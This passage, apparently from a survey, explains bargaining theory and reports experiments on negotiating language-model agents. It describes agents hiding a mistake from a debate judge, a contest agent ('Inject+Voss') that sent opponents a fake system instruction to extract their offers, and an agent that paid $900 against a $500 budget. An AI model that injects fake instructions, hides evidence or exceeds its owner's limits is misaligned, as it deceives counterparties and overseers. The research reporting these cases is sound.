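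That advantage depends on the agents wanting to inform the judge. The collaborative definition assumes they do, but an instruction does not ensure it, as Kenton and colleagues' "Honest Broker" shows. Suppose one agent's developer earns a fee whenever the judge finds no mistake, so the agent hides the evidence of one. A truthful partner that has the evidence can still supply it, but the judge must then work out which agent to believe. If both agents benefit from hiding the mistake, neither will mention it. Competition could help here, provided the reward for exposing the other agent is larger than the benefit of hiding the mistake. Agents whose outside interests are opposed, such as rival advisers, are competing even if the protocol is labelled collaborative.

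Rewarding agents for informing the judge also requires a way to measure how well they do it. When the correct answer becomes known later, a developer can reward agents for moving the judge towards it. But debate is meant for questions that nobody can yet answer. The developer then has only the judge's verdict to go on, so a reward for informing the judge becomes a reward for persuading the judge.

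Even with an answer key, agents may find it hard to learn to inform a judge. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob separately with a reward for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether by supporting or refuting Alice. Bob improved only slowly, although in another test it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that its verdicts were too hard to change.

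## Bargaining theory: how deals are chosen and why they fail

Agents that agree on every fact can still want different deals. Bargaining theory studies which deal they should expect to reach, and why they sometimes reach none even when all would gain from one.

Suppose two firms jointly own a testing machine, and neither may use it without the other's consent. Their agents have to divide 100 hours of machine time. An hour is worth $1,000 to firm A and $500 to firm B, so in thousands of dollars A can gain up to 100 and B up to 50. If A gains *a* and B gains *b*, the deals that use every hour lie on the line *a*/100 + *b*/50 = 1. The feasible deals are these and the ones that leave some hours idle. The no-deal outcome gives both firms nothing. For now, the firms cannot pay each other.

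### Rules for choosing a deal

| Rule | What it maximises | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the gains | 100 | 0 |
| Nash | The product of the gains | 50 | 25 |
| Egalitarian | The smaller gain | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The product may look like an odd thing to maximise. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived it from four conditions:

- **Efficiency.** No other feasible deal is better for both agents.
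- **Symmetry.** If the feasible deals look the same from both sides, both agents gain equally.
- **Independence of scale.** Changing the units of one agent's utility does not change the deal.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing deals that the agents would not have chosen does not change their choice.

If A's gain is measured in units of 50 and B's in units of 25, the line in the example runs from (2, 0) to (0, 2). It is then symmetric between the agents, so efficiency and symmetry require (1, 1), which is (50, 25) in the original units. For sets with other shapes, Nash drew a larger symmetric set around the feasible deals, found its solution and used the fourth condition to remove the extra deals. If the no-deal outcome gives the agents *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> instead of zero, the rule maximises (*a* − *d*<sub>A</sub>)(*b* − *d*<sub>B</sub>).

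The deals picked by the other two rules depend on the units. If each dollar counts double for B, perhaps because B is a poorer firm, the egalitarian rule now picks the same deal as Nash's rule, and the utilitarian rule ranks all the deals on the line equally. The deal picked by Nash's rule doesn't change. That is useful when two agents have no common measure of value, but it also means that the rule ignores who needs the money more.

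Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of reasonable conditions also leads to a unique solution, in which both agents get the same fraction of their highest possible gain. In the example, this solution is also (50, 25), but the two solutions would differ if a maintenance rule limited firm A to 60 hours. Nash's solution would stay the same, because the rule excludes only deals the agents would not have chosen anyway. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would move to (37.5, 31.25), because A's highest possible gain would be lower.

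Payments between the firms would remove much of the conflict between the rules. Firm A could use all 100 hours and share the proceeds. Nash's rule and the egalitarian rule would both give each firm 50, and any split would satisfy the utilitarian rule.

### Alternating offers

Nash's conditions describe the deal but not the haggling that leads to it. Ariel Rubinstein modelled the haggling in 1982, and *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains and extends his model. In his model, two agents take turns proposing a deal. The other agent accepts or, after a delay, makes a counter-offer. Delay makes every deal less valuable, and an agent can ignore any threat that the other would not want to carry out.

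Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10% for both agents. A asks for *x* hours when it proposes, and B offers A *y* hours when B proposes. A accepts if *y* is worth at least as much as getting *x* a round later, so B offers *y* = 0.9*x*. By the same reasoning, A leaves B just enough that B gains nothing by waiting, so 100 − *x* = 0.9(100 − *y*). Solving the two equations gives *x* = 52.6. A opens by asking for that many hours, and B accepts at once and gains 23.7.

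The small advantage of going first shrinks as the rounds get shorter. If each extra round reduces the agents' expected gains by 1%, A gains 50.3 and B 24.9, and as the length of a round approaches zero, their gains approach Nash's (50, 25). Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that this happens whether the agents want to avoid delay or fear that the talks will break down.

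In this model, a more patient agent gets a larger share. If B loses twice as much as A by waiting, A gets two thirds of the hours when rounds are very short, and the gains are 66.7 for A and 16.7 for B.

In the alternating-offers model, an outside option changes the deal only if it is worth more than what a party would get by staying. If A could leave and gain 40 by renting another machine, the deal would stay the same, because A already gets 50. An option worth 60 would force B to give A 60 and keep 20. Putting 40 into Nash's formula as A's no-deal outcome would give A 70 and B 15. That answer is correct in a different case, where A earns an income for as long as the dispute lasts and that income would be worth 40 if the dispute never ended. A then loses less by waiting.

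These precise predictions are fragile. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues shows that if two players divide a dollar in whole cents and each round of delay reduces its value by less than 1%, any division can be an equilibrium. Software agents that exchange offers in milliseconds may lose far less than that by waiting another round. With three players who must all agree, any division can be an equilibrium even when delay greatly reduces the dollar's value. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995), the players also choose actions that affect each other while they disagree, as a union and an employer do during a strike. Even fully rational players with perfect information may then agree only after wasteful delay.

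### Clashing ideas of fairness

Suppose A's developer trained it to insist on Nash's solution, and B's developer trained it to insist on equal gains. A demands 50 and B demands 33.3. Together, these demands require 117 hours, so they reach no deal and both get nothing. The table shows what happens if each agent either makes its own demand or settles for what the other's rule would give it.

| | B demands 25 | B demands 33.3 |
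|---|---|---|
| **A demands 50** | 50, 25 | 0, 0 |
| **A demands 33.3** | 33.3, 25 | 33.3, 33.3 |

This is the normative disagreement that Stastny and colleagues described. It arises because an hour is worth more to one firm than to the other, so each agent can defend the deal it prefers with a respectable principle. If an hour were worth the same to both firms, an equal split would satisfy all three rules.

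Stastny and colleagues trained agents by trial and error to collect coins on a grid. Always collecting shared coins together maximised the agents' total reward but benefited one agent more than the other. A norm that also values equality lets the disadvantaged agent take some coins for itself. An agent trained only to maximise the total sometimes mistook this for cheating and punished it.

The researchers scored each pair from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best possible outcome under at least one of the norms. Separately trained agents scored 0.82 if both maximised the total and 0.95 if both also valued equality. A mixed pair scored 0.12 in one arrangement of roles and 0.92 with the roles reversed, probably because the norms clash only when the disadvantaged agent is the one that wants equality.

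The proposed remedy was an agent with a list of acceptable norms. If its partner seems to be following another norm on the list, the agent picks again at random, and it punishes only behaviour that it still classes as cheating. Replacing the total-maximising agent in the failed pair with an adaptive one raised the score from 0.12 to 0.91, while replacing the other agent instead raised it to 0.69. In a simpler repeated game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no norm in common.

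However, a flexible agent can end up with less than a stubborn one. If A accepts either rule for the machine and B accepts only equal gains, they will settle on (33.3, 33.3), which gives A 16.7 less than it might have won by insisting on the other rule. Each developer would therefore like its own agent to be stubborn and the other's to be flexible.

More intelligence does not remove this problem, since both agents may understand each other's principles perfectly. Talking helps only if at least one of them is willing to change its principle. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate together about which principle to use, but they did not test this.

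### Private information

Some negotiations fail only because the agents do not find a good deal among the many possible ones. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack have no money and barter nine small objects, which they can divide in 512 ways. The deal that maximises the product of their gains has Bill give up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gives up the ball as part of this exchange even though he values it more than Jack does. A contract with 30 yes-or-no terms has more than a billion versions, so agents that search better should find better deals.

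To search well, though, an agent needs to know what the other side values, and Nash assumed that both sides know this fully. In practice a seller gains by exaggerating how much it values an object, and a buyer gains by playing its value down. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this makes some failures unavoidable. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller of a single object, under these assumptions:

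- Each knows only its own value for the object, and the two values are independent.
- The ranges of possible values overlap, and any value within each range can occur.
- Either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- No outsider subsidises the trade.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can ensure that the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

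Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. One way to encourage honest reports is to charge the buyer the seller's reported value and pay the seller the buyer's reported value, so that neither can improve its own price by lying. But if the seller's value is $40 and the buyer's is $60, the buyer pays $40, the seller receives $60 and somebody else must supply the missing $20. The subsidy averages $16.67, which equals the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller average subsidy is enough.

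Without a subsidy, the best procedure in this case allows a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. In a simple game that achieves this, both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus $25, and the buyer bids two thirds of its value plus $8.33. A seller with a value of $40 therefore asks for $51.67, while a buyer with a value of $60 bids $48.33, so they miss a trade worth $20. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail this way, but they are the less valuable ones, so only 16% of the possible gains are lost.

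Cleverer agents or longer conversations cannot overcome this limit. Whatever messages the two sides exchange in equilibrium, a broker could get the same result by asking both for their true values and then playing their strategies for them, so the theorem covers every possible conversation. It does not apply if a seller can prove its costs, for example with audited records, because its value is then no longer private.

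The theorem also has exceptions. If the seller's value can only be $1 or $4 and the buyer's only $0 or $3, with equal chances, a fixed price of $2 allows every worthwhile trade. With several identical assets, Figueroa (2026) finds in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that full efficiency is possible if both parties own some of them but never if one party owns them all.

Designers of agent systems cannot rely on a messaging standard to solve these bargaining problems. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that A2A, a standard that lets agents delegate tasks to each other and negotiate, specifies how messages travel but does not ensure an efficient deal.

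### Racing to commit

In the table of demands for the machine, A should demand 50 if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to settle for 25. B should demand 33.3 if it thinks A is more than three-quarters likely to give way. Two optimistic agents can therefore make incompatible demands even if neither cares about fairness. This resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

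Either agent could improve its position by making itself unable to lower its demand. If A does this and B learns of it, B's best reply is to accept 25. But B has the same reason to bind itself first, and if each does so before hearing from the other, both lose everything.

Economists have long doubted that people can bind themselves so firmly. The 1989 survey describes a model by Crawford in which players can back down, but when they make their demands they do not know how much backing down will cost. They can deadlock, and raising the cost of backing down does not necessarily make deadlock rarer. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) models players who can both commit visibly before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share they claim. These players still agree, but the advantage passes to the responder. If each round of delay reduces the value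 of a deal by 10% and commitment costs almost nothing, the first proposer gets 47.4%, compared with 52.6% without commitment.

Software may be able to commit more firmly than people, because a developer or the agent itself can write the commitment into its code. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this could set off a race to commit. Agents that look only at the consequences of their actions give in to whoever has already committed, so each has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully. In the paper's example, two advanced AI systems each resolve to punish bullies, but one defines bullying as demanding more than Nash's solution and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If the maintenance rule limits A to 60 hours, such agents might refuse to accept less than 50 and 31.25 respectively, which together would take 112.5 hours.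 They would end up in conflict even though both were only trying to avoid exploitation.

One defence is to accept a greedy demand only some of the time. If B considers equal gains fair and A demands 50, B can accept with a probability just below two thirds. A then expects slightly less than 33.3, so it gains nothing by being greedy. The clash does less damage this way, but if A still insists on 50, the machine stands idle about a third of the time.

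Another idea is for an agent to make its own commitments before learning or predicting the other agent's. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* used this idea to argue that superintelligent systems would escape commitment races, but its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in April 2025. The revised proposal is meant only to prevent a disaster when the two agents' demands overlap slightly.

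It is therefore unclear whether more intelligence would help. A more intelligent agent may foresee the danger, but an agent that is good at predicting others is also easier to influence with an early commitment. Communication helps if it happens before the agents commit. Afterwards, it can help the agent that committed first, because a commitment influences only those who know about it.

### Safe Pareto improvements

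The two agents could agree in advance to split the difference if their demands clash, giving A 41.7 and B 29.2. But A will not sign if it expects B to give way, since it would then get 50, and B will not sign if it expects A to give way, since it would then get 33.3. Even an agent that expects to give way has a reason to claim that it won't.

A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem by leaving no party worse off, and at least one better off, however the original game would have gone. The agents therefore need not agree on what would have happened. If the firms can pay each other, A can take all 100 hours and pay B 40. A is left with 60 and B with 40, each more than it was demanding.

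Such a generous deal is often impossible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study a subtler method, in which the agents play a symbolic copy of their game and commit to turn its result into real actions and payments. In one version of Chicken, the second player also has the option to concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose this, since swerving always gives it more. But the players can use the 8 to improve every other outcome:

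| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If in the copy the first player dares and the second swerves, the second player actually concedes and the first pays the second 3. If both dare in the copy, a lottery makes them actually collide with probability 5/12 and otherwise makes both swerve.

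Each payoff in the copy is half the original plus 2.5. This keeps the incentives the same, so the players should make the same choices. A plan that only made the collision less bad would encourage both players to dare. The argument assumes that agents treat games with the same structure alike, which an agent trained on particular situations might not do.

The need to preserve incentives also limits the method. Without payments, it cannot help the two firms with the machine. The deals (50, 25) and (33.3, 33.3) both use every hour, so an improvement would have to leave A's payoffs of 50 and 33.3 unchanged. A formula that multiplies each payoff by one number and adds another can leave two different payoffs unchanged only if it leaves all of them unchanged, including the zero that A gets from a clash.

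An outside investor can sometimes help. Suppose the players in Chicken get a total of −18 if they collide and 6 otherwise. They can commit to avoid the real collision even if both dare in the copy, and to pay the investor the 24 that this saves. Both daring in the copy then leaves them as badly off as a real collision would, so they have the same reason to avoid it, but the investor pays them in advance for the chance of receiving the 24. An investor who puts that chance at 1 in 36 should pay up to 2/3.

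Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the methods without outsiders on 50,000 random games for each number of actions per player from three to nine. Adding payments to the symbolic games made safe improvements considerably more common and more valuable, but the agents must still choose one of these improvements. In the machine example, A could pay B anything from 33.3 to 50 and leave both with at least what they demanded, so they have to bargain over the difference of 16.7. Payments also tended to make this second bargaining problem harder in the random games.

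A simpler version works for threats. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves a market. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal, which makes it care as much about stopping the rival from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the $100 instead, which would be equally effective as a threat but would not hurt Bob if carried out.

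In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models respond the same way to threats to burn money as to ordinary threats, using 101 scenarios. Further training and a three-step procedure both worked much better than explaining the idea in a prompt. The procedure uses separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and ask for a response without mentioning the surrogate goal. The procedure had the fewest side effects on the models' other behaviour.

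The rival must also believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. Even then, the two threats work equally well, so the rival has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could make his agent less likely to give in to harmful threats, but that would be risky if a rival failed to notice the surrogate goal and made a harmful threat.

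## How language-model agents negotiate in experiments

Bargaining theory describes how rational agents should negotiate. Researchers can study how language-model agents actually negotiate by measuring whether they reach a deal, how much joint surplus the deal creates, who gets that surplus and how long the talks take. Agents that do well on one of these measures often do badly on another.

### Warm and dominant agents

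For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a contest in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so they differed only in their instructions. In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, a job contract and a rental contract. Every agent negotiated with every other agent in both roles, for a total of about 180,000 negotiations.

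The furniture negotiations were only about price, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The contract negotiations covered several issues, so each side could give way on those that mattered less to it. If the two sides failed to agree on a contract, each got 500 points out of a possible 3,500.

GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests). The table shows how an agent's own result changed, on average, with a 50-point increase in either trait.

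| Negotiation | Average result | 50 more points of warmth, all negotiations | 50 more points of warmth, deals only | 50 more points of dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $37 | +$6 | −$6 | No significant difference |
| Chair | $28 | +$3 | No significant difference | +$4 |
| Job contract | 1,634 points | +112 | −33 | +28 |
| Rental contract | 1,900 points | +226 | −90 | No significant difference |

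Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although they tended to get slightly worse terms. Between 63% and 75% of negotiations ended in agreement, depending on the scenario. In the job negotiation, the two sides together earned about 4,300 points from a deal, almost regardless of the agents' style, and 1,000 if they failed to agree. Failed negotiations therefore accounted for most of the lost joint surplus.

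Agents tended to do better when their opponents were warmer, as well as when they were warmer themselves. In the rental negotiation, a 50-point increase in an opponent's warmth was associated with a gain of 325 points for the agent, compared with about 228 for the same increase in the agent's own warmth. Even so, people who entered both rounds tended to make their agents less warm and more dominant in the second round.

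Dominance was associated with better terms in only two of the four scenarios. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents were also more likely to reach deadlock. But once Vaccaro and colleagues accounted for warmth, dominance had no significant relationship with the deal rate in any scenario, so the deadlocks seem to come from coldness. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents often walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0", which was told to build rapport and then extract as much value as possible, reached deals and got good terms.

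All these results are correlations. The researchers did not assign warmth at random, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. Warmth and dominance together explained at most about 1% of the variation in agents' earnings across negotiations. Longer conversations ended in deadlock more often, but agents whose positions are far apart will naturally talk for longer, so cutting the conversation short might not help. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating anyway.

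GPT-4o-mini did not negotiate shrewdly either. In one exchange, a very warm seller asked $100 for the chair. The buyer replied that a local store had a similar one for $120 and asked for a price closer to that. The seller then dropped its price to $90, and they settled on $80.

Some successful agents used tactics that would be hard for people to copy. The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its goals, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities before every negotiation, and kept this analysis hidden. Another agent, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their offers from first to final, with an assurance that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. It was one of the best at claiming value, but its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 12% for the impression it left. The contest did not test each tactic separately, so it can't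 show how much these tactics contributed to the results.

### A market for real belongings

In Project Deal, Anthropic assigned models at random, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the 69 participating employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's chat platform, without asking the employees to approve any deal. The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

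The prices totaled just over $4,000. This total doesn't measure the joint surplus, which depends on how much more the buyers valued the goods than the sellers did. One employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the employee already owned.

All the agents in the real market ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic also ran three simulated markets with the same people and goods. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, without knowing it. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, compared with a median price of $12. Opus also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

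The price differences are slightly weaker evidence than the number of deals, because Anthropic could compare prices only for items that sold, and the model may have influenced which items sold.

People had trouble noticing the weaker model's disadvantage even when they compared their results side by side. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unlike the researchers, people in a real market would never see what a better agent would have got them.

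### Do instructions to be aggressive work?

In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher. Adjusting for asking prices reduced the difference to about $1, which was not significant. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, which was not significant either.

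This result is compatible with the finding that dominant agents got better terms for the chair and the job contract, because Project Deal was too small to rule out a useful effect. Within its margin of error, aggressive buyers could have paid anywhere from about $3 less to about $4.50 more per item, so aggression might have helped buyers as much as having Opus did. The contest had tens of thousands of negotiations per scenario, enough to detect much smaller effects.

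The instructions also differed in strength. Vaccaro and colleagues told the model to forget everything it knew about negotiation and follow only the participant's advice. In Project Deal, the instructions came from an interview of less than ten minutes. The opponents had different options too. A buyer in a market can leave a stubborn seller for another, while the contest agents faced one opponent at a time. Asking for a high price is itself an aggressive tactic, so a comparison that controls for asking prices may remove some of the effect of aggression.

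### Negotiating with private information

Unlike the previous two studies, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compared its agents with fully rational ones, using a negotiation over a supply contract. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 40 units or 80. For up to ten rounds, the two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. They get nothing if they fail to agree.

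As a benchmark, Liang and Xu calculated how agents would play in equilibrium if they updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They then had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate with copies of themselves in 2,160 games.

| Agents | Deals reached | Share of possible joint surplus | Average rounds | Deals that lose money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | 100% | 100% | 1.25 | 0% |
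| Three flagship models | 100% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0% |
| Three mid-tier models | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Three older models | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

Private information does not have to prevent deals here, because both sides know that a profitable contract exists at any level of demand. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit applies when a trade might not be worthwhile.

A model can reach deals often and still make bad ones. GPT-4o-mini, the model from the contest, reached a deal in at least 90% of its games, but 36.2% of its games ended in a contract that lost money for one side, despite instructions to reject such contracts. In most of the bad deals across all models, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from sales. A simple profit calculation before signing would prevent this.

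GPT-4o-mini's much lower deal rate in the contest also shows that results depend heavily on the set-up. The contest agents had alternatives to a deal, explicit permission to walk away, and instructions from hundreds of different people. Refusing a deal can be the right decision when the alternative is better. Stronger models avoid many of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, so the contest's findings on warmth may not apply to them.

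The harm from extra rounds depends on how much value a deal loses with delay. In one version, both agents were told that each extra round reduced the value of a deal by 10%. The models then captured 74.7% of the possible joint surplus, compared with 97.5% for rational agents. In practice, a round between software agents takes seconds, so the loss would usually be much smaller unless a person has to approve each offer. Liang and Xu describe their figures as a stress test.

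Differences in patience affected how the models split the surplus, but the splits were closer to equal than theory predicts. When each round of delay reduced the deal's value by 60% for the buyer and 10% for the seller, language-model buyers got 40% of the surplus, whereas rational buyers would have got about 13%. When the two rates were swapped, language-model buyers got 71%, whereas rational buyers would have got about 91%.

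Liang and Xu suggest that a firm could get better terms by telling its agent to be more patient than the firm really is. But in their experiment, each agent knew the other's true patience setting. A firm that secretly changed its agent's instructions would still have to convince the other side that its agent was that patient, and the other firm could use the same tactic.

### When one agent is more capable

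Liang and Xu also paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. As the seller, GPT-5.2 kept about 65% of the surplus and made an average profit of $931. When the models switched roles, GPT-5-mini kept about 48% and made $680. Together they created about the same share of the possible surplus as when each model negotiated with a copy of itself, so the gap in ability changed how they divided the money without making their deals less efficient.

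A model can find efficient deals and still get a small share of the surplus. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the possible surplus when it negotiated with itself, but as a seller it kept only 27.3% against the flagship models from OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9% as a seller and 66.7% as a buyer. Firms that choose a model by its general ability may therefore get worse terms than they expect.

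An earlier study found smaller price differences in consumer markets. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than in an equal match, while sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. These figures are closer than they look because the first is a share of the price and the second is a share of profit. If a seller's profit is 15% of its price, a 2% price cut reduces that profit by about 13%.

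Some agents also failed to stay within their owners' limits. One with a $500 budget paid $900 for an iPhone listed at $1,000. Counting that as a successful deal at a 10% discount would ignore that the owner had not agreed to spend that much.

### People, language models and a Bayesian program

Two groups can bargain in very different ways and still create a similar joint surplus. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a program that used Bayes' rule to learn what its opponents valued.

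Groups of three received ten chips of each colour, with two to four colours in play. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, both gain when the first gives the second some blue chips for the same number of green ones. Each player could propose three trades, and the others could only accept or refuse. Each group was made up entirely of people or of one kind of agent.

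The researchers measured joint surplus as a percentage of the surplus a planner who knew everyone's values could achieve without making anyone worse off. The Bayesian programs reached 74–80%, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o reached 54–69%, and Gemini reached 42–45%. With three colours, GPT-4o scored 62% and people 59%, a negligible difference.

People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes at a loss, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. The Bayesian programs asked for more than they offered, and their opponents often refused, but the programs still achieved the highest joint surplus. A refusal used up only one of nine turns and gave them information about what the others valued.

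The comparison favored the Bayesian programs because they accepted any trade that brought an immediate gain, while people might refuse an unfair offer on principle or hold out for a better one. The groups were never mixed, so the study also does not show whether a Bayesian program would exploit GPT-4o's generosity.

Language models are not always generous negotiators. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and found that the models tended to start from one extreme of the range of possible deals and stick to fixed targets, however strong their position was. The human negotiators adapted more to the situation.

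### Would a fixed offer do as well?

These experiments mostly compare negotiators with one another or with an ideal. Judging negotiation itself would require comparing it with a simpler way of setting terms, such as a fixed price.

Albayaydh and Zhao compared ways for agents to negotiate, running 30 trials per condition with each of two models. Agents that negotiated in free conversation reached a deal about 97% of the time with one model and 93% with the other. A fixed format for offers raised both figures to 100%, and an automatic check of each message made the results more consistent. The improvement in the deal rate is small for so few trials, and the fixed format is still a form of negotiation. Albayaydh and Zhao also tested an auction, but as a separate task, so the results do not show whether auctions or negotiation work better.

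The numbers in Liang and Xu's supply game can be used to calculate how a fixed offer would do. Suppose the seller refuses to haggle and posts two contracts, one for 33 units at $1,890 and one for 80 units at $4,460. A buyer with low demand expects to earn about $1,894 from 33 units, so it takes the small contract and makes $4. A buyer with high demand takes the large contract because it would make about $101, compared with $90 from the small one.

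| Buyer's demand | Contract chosen | Buyer's profit | Seller's profit | Share of possible joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33 units | $4 | $900 | 94% |
| High | 80 units | $101 | $2,060 | 100% |

If both kinds of buyer are equally likely, the posted contracts capture 97% of the possible joint surplus on average, in a single round. By negotiating, the nine models captured 95.4% and the three flagship models captured 98.9%. If delay reduces the surplus, the posted contracts do much better than any of these models.

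This calculation assumes that the seller can work out the right contracts and that the buyer chooses correctly between them, which GPT-4o-mini might not manage. It also assumes that the seller can commit to not haggling, because otherwise the buyer could hold out for a better price.

In this game, negotiation adds little or nothing to the joint surplus, but it greatly changes how the surplus is divided. Buyers in the experiment got 53.5% of the surplus on average by negotiating, whereas the buyer gets less than 5% with the posted contracts. The buyer would therefore much prefer to negotiate, and a seller that could credibly refuse to haggle would prefer the fixed offer.

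## Acting while disagreement remains

Agents may still disagree after exchanging all their evidence, for instance because they started from different priors, or they may run out of time. The firms must decide what to do with the batch anyway, and they can often do so without first agreeing on the facts.

### Three ways to handle the batch

Suppose the firms split every gain and loss equally, so their agents disagree only about the facts. In this version of the purchase, accepting the batch earns $100,000 if it is sound and loses $200,000 if it is faulty. Rejecting it earns nothing. An inspection costs $30,000 and reveals any fault, so the firms can then accept the batch if it is sound and reject it otherwise.

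| Probability of a fault | Accept | Inspect | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (agent A) | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| 40% (agent B) | −20 | 30 | 0 |
| 25% (average) | 25 | 45 | 0 |
| 7% (Bayes' rule, independent evidence, shared prior of 50%) | 79 | 63 | 0 |

A would accept the batch and B would inspect it. The average of their estimates favours inspecting, but if the estimates rest on independent evidence and a shared prior of 50%, the firms should accept it without inspection.

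If *p* is the probability of a fault, accepting is worth 100 − 300*p* and inspecting is worth 70 − 100*p*. Accepting is best when *p* is below 15%, inspecting when it is between 15% and 70%, and rejecting when it is above 70%. The agents therefore only need to agree on whether *p* is above 15%. If their estimates were 20% and 60%, they would disagree more than they do now, but both would inspect.

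### When to gather information

An inspection is worth the difference between the expected payoff with a free inspection and the best expected payoff without one. On A's estimate, a free inspection would raise the payoff from 70 to 90, so an inspection is worth 20, which is less than its price. On B's estimate, the firms would reject an unchecked batch, so a free inspection would raise the payoff from 0 to 60, and an inspection is worth 60. The value peaks at 67 when the probability of a fault is one third, because accepting and rejecting an unchecked batch then have the same expected payoff.

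The agents can also gather information by asking each other what their estimates are based on. Suppose they think it equally likely that their combined evidence points to 7% and that it points to 40%. Without asking, they would inspect. If the evidence points to 40%, they will still inspect, but if it points to 7%, they will accept the batch and gain $16,000 compared with inspecting. Asking is therefore worth about $8,000, which easily justifies a few messages between software agents, but not a week's delay that costs the firms $10,000.

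### Choosing without a single probability

Maximising expected utility requires one probability for each event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of rational choice, but lists imprecise probabilities among its four main challenges. A group that cannot agree on one figure could keep the range from 10% to 40% and prefer one action to another only if it does better throughout that range. This rules out rejecting the batch, since inspecting is always better, but does not settle whether to accept or inspect it.

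Maximin picks the action with the best worst case. Minimax regret picks the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an action's payoff and the best available payoff. Either rule can apply to the agents' two estimates or directly to the two possible conditions of the batch.

| | Accept | Inspect | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected payoff on either estimate | −20 | 30 | 0 |
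| Largest regret on either estimate | 50 | 10 | 70 |
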